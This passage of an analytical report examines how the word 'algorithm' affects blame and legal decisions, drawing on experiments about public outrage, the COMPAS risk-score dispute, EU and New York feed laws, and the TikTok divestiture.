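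The difference arose mostly because people were less ready to believe that an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They became more outraged when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it, which supports Gillespie's advice to keep the designers in view. The finding is in some tension with the Twitter result, because here people did treat a "self-learning" algorithm leniently. Perhaps people think a system that learns is capable enough to be at fault for a bad choice of posts, but not capable of disliking women.

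Bigman and colleagues also asked about outrage at the company, as distinct from outrage at the discrimination. Before participants heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged by a company's use of an algorithm than by its use of a specialist (24 points against 11). Afterwards the scores did not differ significantly (64.5 for the algorithm and 60.2 for the specialist). The news had raised outrage less in the algorithm's case, but from a higher starting point. In another study, participants judged two companies side by side and evaluated the one with the algorithm less negatively (54 against 60). That company also got less praise when it hired unusually many women. A company that uses an algorithm may therefore get less credit for good results, which one would not expect from Gillespie's account of the talisman.

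Technical knowledge did not remove the leniency towards algorithms. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the gap in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. But whether an algorithm was to blame made no significant difference to how far the workers wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women.

### Judging a company and suing it

Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reached a result less favourable to companies in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They gave a representative sample of 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, a well-qualified applicant fails to get a job. In the other, a state agency wrongly suspects an unemployed person of fraud and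 refuses benefits. In each story, either people or "an Artificial Intelligence algorithm" makes the decision.

Respondents were more likely to call the algorithm's decisions unfair, inaccurate and hard to understand than a human's, though they saw no consistent difference in bias. When they imagined themselves as the person in the story, they were slightly more willing to take legal action against an algorithm's decision than a human's.

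These results conflict less than they seem to. Bigman and colleagues told participants that discrimination had occurred, which made motive important, and people doubt that an algorithm has bad motives. Treyger and colleagues did not mention prejudice, so the algorithm's lack of it made little difference to participants' judgements, and their general dislike of automated decisions could show in their answers. Bigman's participants had shown the same dislike before they heard about the discrimination.

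The legal questions also gave respondents different roles. Bigman and colleagues asked for something like a juror's verdict on a company, while Treyger and colleagues asked whether the injured person would complain. Both could be right, in which case companies would face at least as many complaints about algorithms as about human decision-makers, but find juries more sympathetic to them in discrimination cases when an algorithm made the decision. Treyger and colleagues instead expect judges and juries to be harsher on algorithms. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the finding about complaints, because respondents did not have to decide whether anyone was liable.

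### Changing the style of a whole text

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that presented the same facts in either anthropomorphic or plainer wording. Between January and May 2026, American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommender systems. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. Some questions described a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility.

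One pair of texts resembles the contrast between blaming "Facebook's algorithm" and blaming Facebook. The human-like version calls recommender systems "smart engines" that make predictions and influence what people buy, while the plainer version calls them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use for these purposes. If mentioning the companies made readers hold them more responsible, this comparison should have had a good chance of showing it.

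Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for or against an effect. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the responsibility of developers, and was inconclusive on the other. When they analysed the technologies separately, they found weak evidence of one effect, on whether AI would match human teachers.

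Hou and colleagues included the articles about catastrophe to check that reading could change people's minds in one session. The articles did make people think worse of AI's effect on society and of safety testing. But they did not change how people ranked developers either, with a Bayes factor of 3.27 in favour of no change. The experiment therefore showed that the method could detect changes in some opinions, but not that it could detect a change in how people assigned responsibility. The ranking also had only three places, so people who already put the developer first had no way to show that they now blamed the developer more.

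A larger difficulty with testing Gillespie's claims this way is that participants in both groups had already spent years hearing about "the algorithm" and "AI". Comparing the groups cancels out that shared history, so it can show the effect of reading one more text but not the effect of those years. The experiments that changed a label or the source of an error have the same limitation. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure has an effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a large population.

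Their result on trust agrees with a 2024 experiment they cite, by Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender. In that experiment, human-like descriptions did not change trust in AI products overall, although the effect may have depended on the product and the wording. Inie, Zukerman and Bender nevertheless proposed new names for AI in 2026. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that a single article that used the new names would change readers' minds. The proposal therefore has to be justified by greater accuracy, or by effects that build up over years.

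## How laws and public disputes use the word

Statutes, legal opinions and government memos record decisions and the reasons for them, so they can show whether the several meanings of "algorithm" ever change an official decision, which experiments with readers cannot. Gillespie drafted the essay before any of the following disputes began, so applying its distinctions to them is this report's interpretation, except where a source makes the same distinction.

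### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again, and courts can consult its scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest whatever the person's race.

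Both descriptions could be accurate. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) explain in *This Thing Called Fairness* that a tool cannot meet both standards when one group has a higher re-arrest rate than the other, as in Broward County.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests among those rated high-risk | 36 of 60 | 12 of 20 |
| New arrests among those rated low-risk | 4 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
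| High-risk ratings among those with no new arrest | 24 of 60 | 8 of 80 |

In both groups, people rated high-risk have a 60 per cent chance of re-arrest and people rated low-risk have a 10 per cent chance, so the ratings meet Northpointe's standard. But 40 per cent of the people in group A who were not re-arrested had been rated high-risk, compared with 10 per cent in group B. A higher cut-off for group A would narrow that gap, but a high-risk rating would then mean a different chance of re-arrest in each group.

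Mulligan and colleagues blame the dispute mainly on the word "fairness". In an aside, they distinguish technologists' use of "algorithm" from its use in other fields, much as Gillespie does. Some writers use both senses. The communications scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos defines the word narrowly, then discusses algorithms' mistakes and biases, which Mulligan and colleagues think makes sense only with the wider meaning.

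But the COMPAS dispute did not divide people along those lines. ProPublica's journalists were outsiders, yet they judged the scoring tool in isolation, just as Northpointe did. The tool is more than an algorithm in the narrow sense, since it includes the cut-off for "high-risk" and depends on past arrest data, but looking only at the tool leaves out how courts use its scores. In research by Angèle Christin that Mulligan and colleagues cite, one senior judge said, "I don't look at the numbers," and probation officers adjusted what they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. An audit of the scores might reveal little about who ends up in jail.

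A wider view also includes remedies that neither side was debating. Courts could, for example, remind people of their hearing dates, or use low scores to release people automatically without using high scores to detain them. Legislatures had turned to risk scores partly because they believed algorithms lack a judge's prejudices. This resembles Gillespie's talisman, except that governments were using it.

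The COMPAS dispute is weak evidence that confusion about "algorithm" changes decisions. Even if everyone had agreed on what the word meant, ProPublica and Northpointe would still have disagreed about which errors were unfair. Their choice of what to examine narrowed the debate, but Mulligan and colleagues do not trace any court's decision to that choice.

### Feeds "without an algorithm"

People who ask for a social media feed "without an algorithm" usually want the newest posts first, from accounts they chose to follow. But sorting posts by date takes an algorithm in the narrow sense, so a law that literally banned algorithms from feeds would ban the chronological feed too. Beffara (2024), in *L'algorithme*, cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's requirement that a person with pencil and paper could carry out each step of an algorithm, and anyone could sort dated posts that way.

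These users mostly dislike the company's goal of keeping them looking and its use of their past behaviour to predict what will do so. A chronological feed also has a goal, to put recent posts first, and it favours accounts that post often. But users can predict what it will do, and a company can run it without studying them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 avoids the difficulty by regulating "recommender systems", which Article 3 defines by function. The term covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to determine its order or prominence, so a chronological feed counts. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines,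 those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer for each recommender system at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests.

An option without profiling need not be chronological. A platform could rank posts by their total clicks, show every user the same order, and still decide how much a click counts. Article 27 would require it to explain why clicks matter, but not to publish the weight it gives them. Someone who switched to this option to avoid "the algorithm" would still see posts ranked by the company's judgement about what deserves attention, though no longer by a profile of them.

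New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, defines the feeds it restricts by the data they use. An "addictive feed" is one that recommends, selects or prioritises posts from users based at least partly on information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device. Exceptions include posts from accounts the viewer has subscribed to and answers to a search. Platforms may not show addictive feeds to people under 18 without a parent's consent. The legislature left the details to the state's Attorney General, who proposed rules in September 2025. The Act takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

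Despite its name, this definition does not test whether a feed is addictive. It would cover a feed that used a child's viewing history to suggest chemistry lessons, but not an endless list of the state's most popular videos, identical for every teenager, even if that list held their attention for hours. Legislators accepted this imprecision because an investigator can apply the definition by finding out what data the feed uses.

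In both laws, the drafters responded to a complaint about "the algorithm" without using the word to define what they were regulating. The Digital Services Act does refer to "algorithmic systems" when it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The broad term helps here because the company must find out which part of its service causes the harm.

### What changed hands at TikTok

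The sale of TikTok's American business is a stronger test, because one government decision rested partly on what had happened to "the algorithm". A 2024 US law barred American companies from distributing or hosting the short-video app unless its Chinese creator, ByteDance, gave up control through a "qualified divestiture". The divestiture had to rule out continuing ties between ByteDance and the American operation, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The law does not define "algorithm", though it does define "source code".

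In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that under the proposed deal a new American joint venture would receive a licensed copy of TikTok's algorithm. Two days later President Trump approved the plan in the executive order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025). The order gave the joint venture control of "the operation of the algorithms and code" and required that "all recommendation models, including algorithms" that used American users' data be retrained. It did not mention a licence or settle who would own the algorithms, code or models.

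The deal closed in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 per cent of the venture. According to Fortune (2026), it looked much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years before. In the venture's founding statement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the new company promised to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American data and to keep it in a US cloud run by the software company Oracle. The statement, which did not mention a licence either, left advertising, marketing and e-commerce with TikTok's global business.

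In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the venture's chief executive. Markey (2026) said that ByteDance had agreed to license its algorithm and argued that this was exactly the kind of tie Congress had meant to cut. He then asked what the licence covered, with separate questions about parts that the public statements had grouped together.

| Part of the system | What the joint venture promised | What Markey asked |
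|---|---|---|
| Source code | To review it continuously, with Oracle's help | Did ByteDance hand over one copy, or does it still oversee the code? |
| Recommendation models | To retrain them on American data | Which models, on what data and by when? |
| Content moderation | To make the decisions itself | Does ByteDance license any of the software used for it? |

These differences matter because retraining changes the settings that a system derives from examples, but can leave the code and the goal, such as keeping people watching longer, unchanged. If ByteDance's code contained a rule that hid videos on some political subject, retraining on American data would not remove it. Reviewers might find the rule by reading the code, but Markey cites a Justice Department official's declaration that there were about two billion lines, which Oracle expected to take three years to review. The official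 doubted that even a complete review could show that the app's features served only commercial ends.

A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices, along with any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owns. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (July 2026) that the law no longer covered the American version. It reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" this version, because the joint venture was retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on American data. Since the venture was revising the most critical part of the software, the office wrote, it would be inaccurate to attribute the app's "current, operative codebase" to ByteDance.

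That inference moves from the system's settings to its code, which can stay the same when the settings change. "Updating" could include rewriting code, but the company letter the lawyers relied on described updating the algorithm on user data, and the lawyers did not examine who had written the code. They needed the inference because the 2022 law applies to anything ByteDance developed, whoever owns it now. On August 10, *Rescission of M-23-13*, by the White House budget director, Vought (2026), withdrew the guidance that had enforced the ban and allowed TikTok on government devices again.

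Most of the lawyers' analysis, however, concerned the word "owned" rather than "algorithm". They took "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which a 19.9 per cent stake was not. Techdirt mocked that reading in the headline *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel had given the same advice privately in February and March, and put it on record in the July opinion. The loose use of "algorithm" made the decision easier to justify, but nothing in the documents shows that a more exact term would have changed it.

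The argument about the licence is now before a federal appeals court in Washington. Two shareholders in rival technology companies and a former ByteDance employee are suing the President and the acting Attorney General. Their amended petition, attached to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), alleges that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, and that the two businesses share software and machine-learning models. It claims that this is the cooperation the 2024 law forbids. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that the case should be dismissed because the petitioners sued too late and have not suffered the kind of injury required to sue. The case was still open in mid-November 2026. If the government wins on either ground, the judges need not decide what counts as cooperation over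 an algorithm.

### Deciding what a law covers

When New York City tried to regulate its own agencies' use of algorithms, it first had trouble deciding what the rules should cover. A 2017 council bill would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. Source code is only one part of such a system, and it might have explained little without the data or the agency's goals. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force on "automated decision systems" and defined these as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help to make them.

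Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet formula that helps an official rank applications. Task force members spent much of their time on the definition, and published recommendations in November 2019 without agreeing on what it should cover. While the task force was at work, Mulligan and colleagues suggested that it might benefit from better tools for discussing fairness across disciplines. A shared vocabulary would not have made up for the city's failure to provide a full list of the systems agencies were using. Without that list, members had to argue about the definition without knowing all the systems it might apply to. In 2022 the council required agencies to report every year on the "algorithmic tools" they use.

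Article 3 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system by its technique, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude traditional heuristics, some simple statistical predictions, and basic data processing such as sorting and filtering records. A plain chronological feed is therefore not an AI system under the AI Act, although it is a recommender system under the Digital Services Act.

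This excludes spreadsheets, but it can also treat two systems differently when they produce the same results. Suppose two agencies rank benefit claims with the same formula and weights. Officials at one agency chose the weights in a meeting, while the other agency derived them from old cases by machine learning. Both would put the same families at the bottom of the list, but only the second agency could be using an AI system under the Act. The difference may matter to an engineer looking for errors in the training data, but it matters less to the families. It also gives an agency that wants to avoid the Act a reason to set its weights by hand.

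Laws might avoid some of this trouble by specifying who is responsible for the system. A company that must explain its feed, or pay for the harm the feed causes, gains little by blaming the data rather than the algorithm. The duties in the Digital Services Act and New York City's reporting requirement work roughly this way.

TikTok shows the limits of that approach. Both American laws named ByteDance, and the dispute moved to "developed", "owned" and "cooperation", the words that connected ByteDance to the app. Naming a company settles who must act, but when a law lets a company escape a ban by giving something up, somebody has to determine whether it has done so. A ban on "any cooperation" over an undefined algorithm could easily cover a licence, so the loose wording did not favour ByteDance on its face. The President's power to decide whether the sale qualified mattered more, and he had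 postponed enforcement four times before approving the plan. A list of the code, trained models and data that ByteDance had to hand over would have made that decision easier to check, though the President would still have made it.
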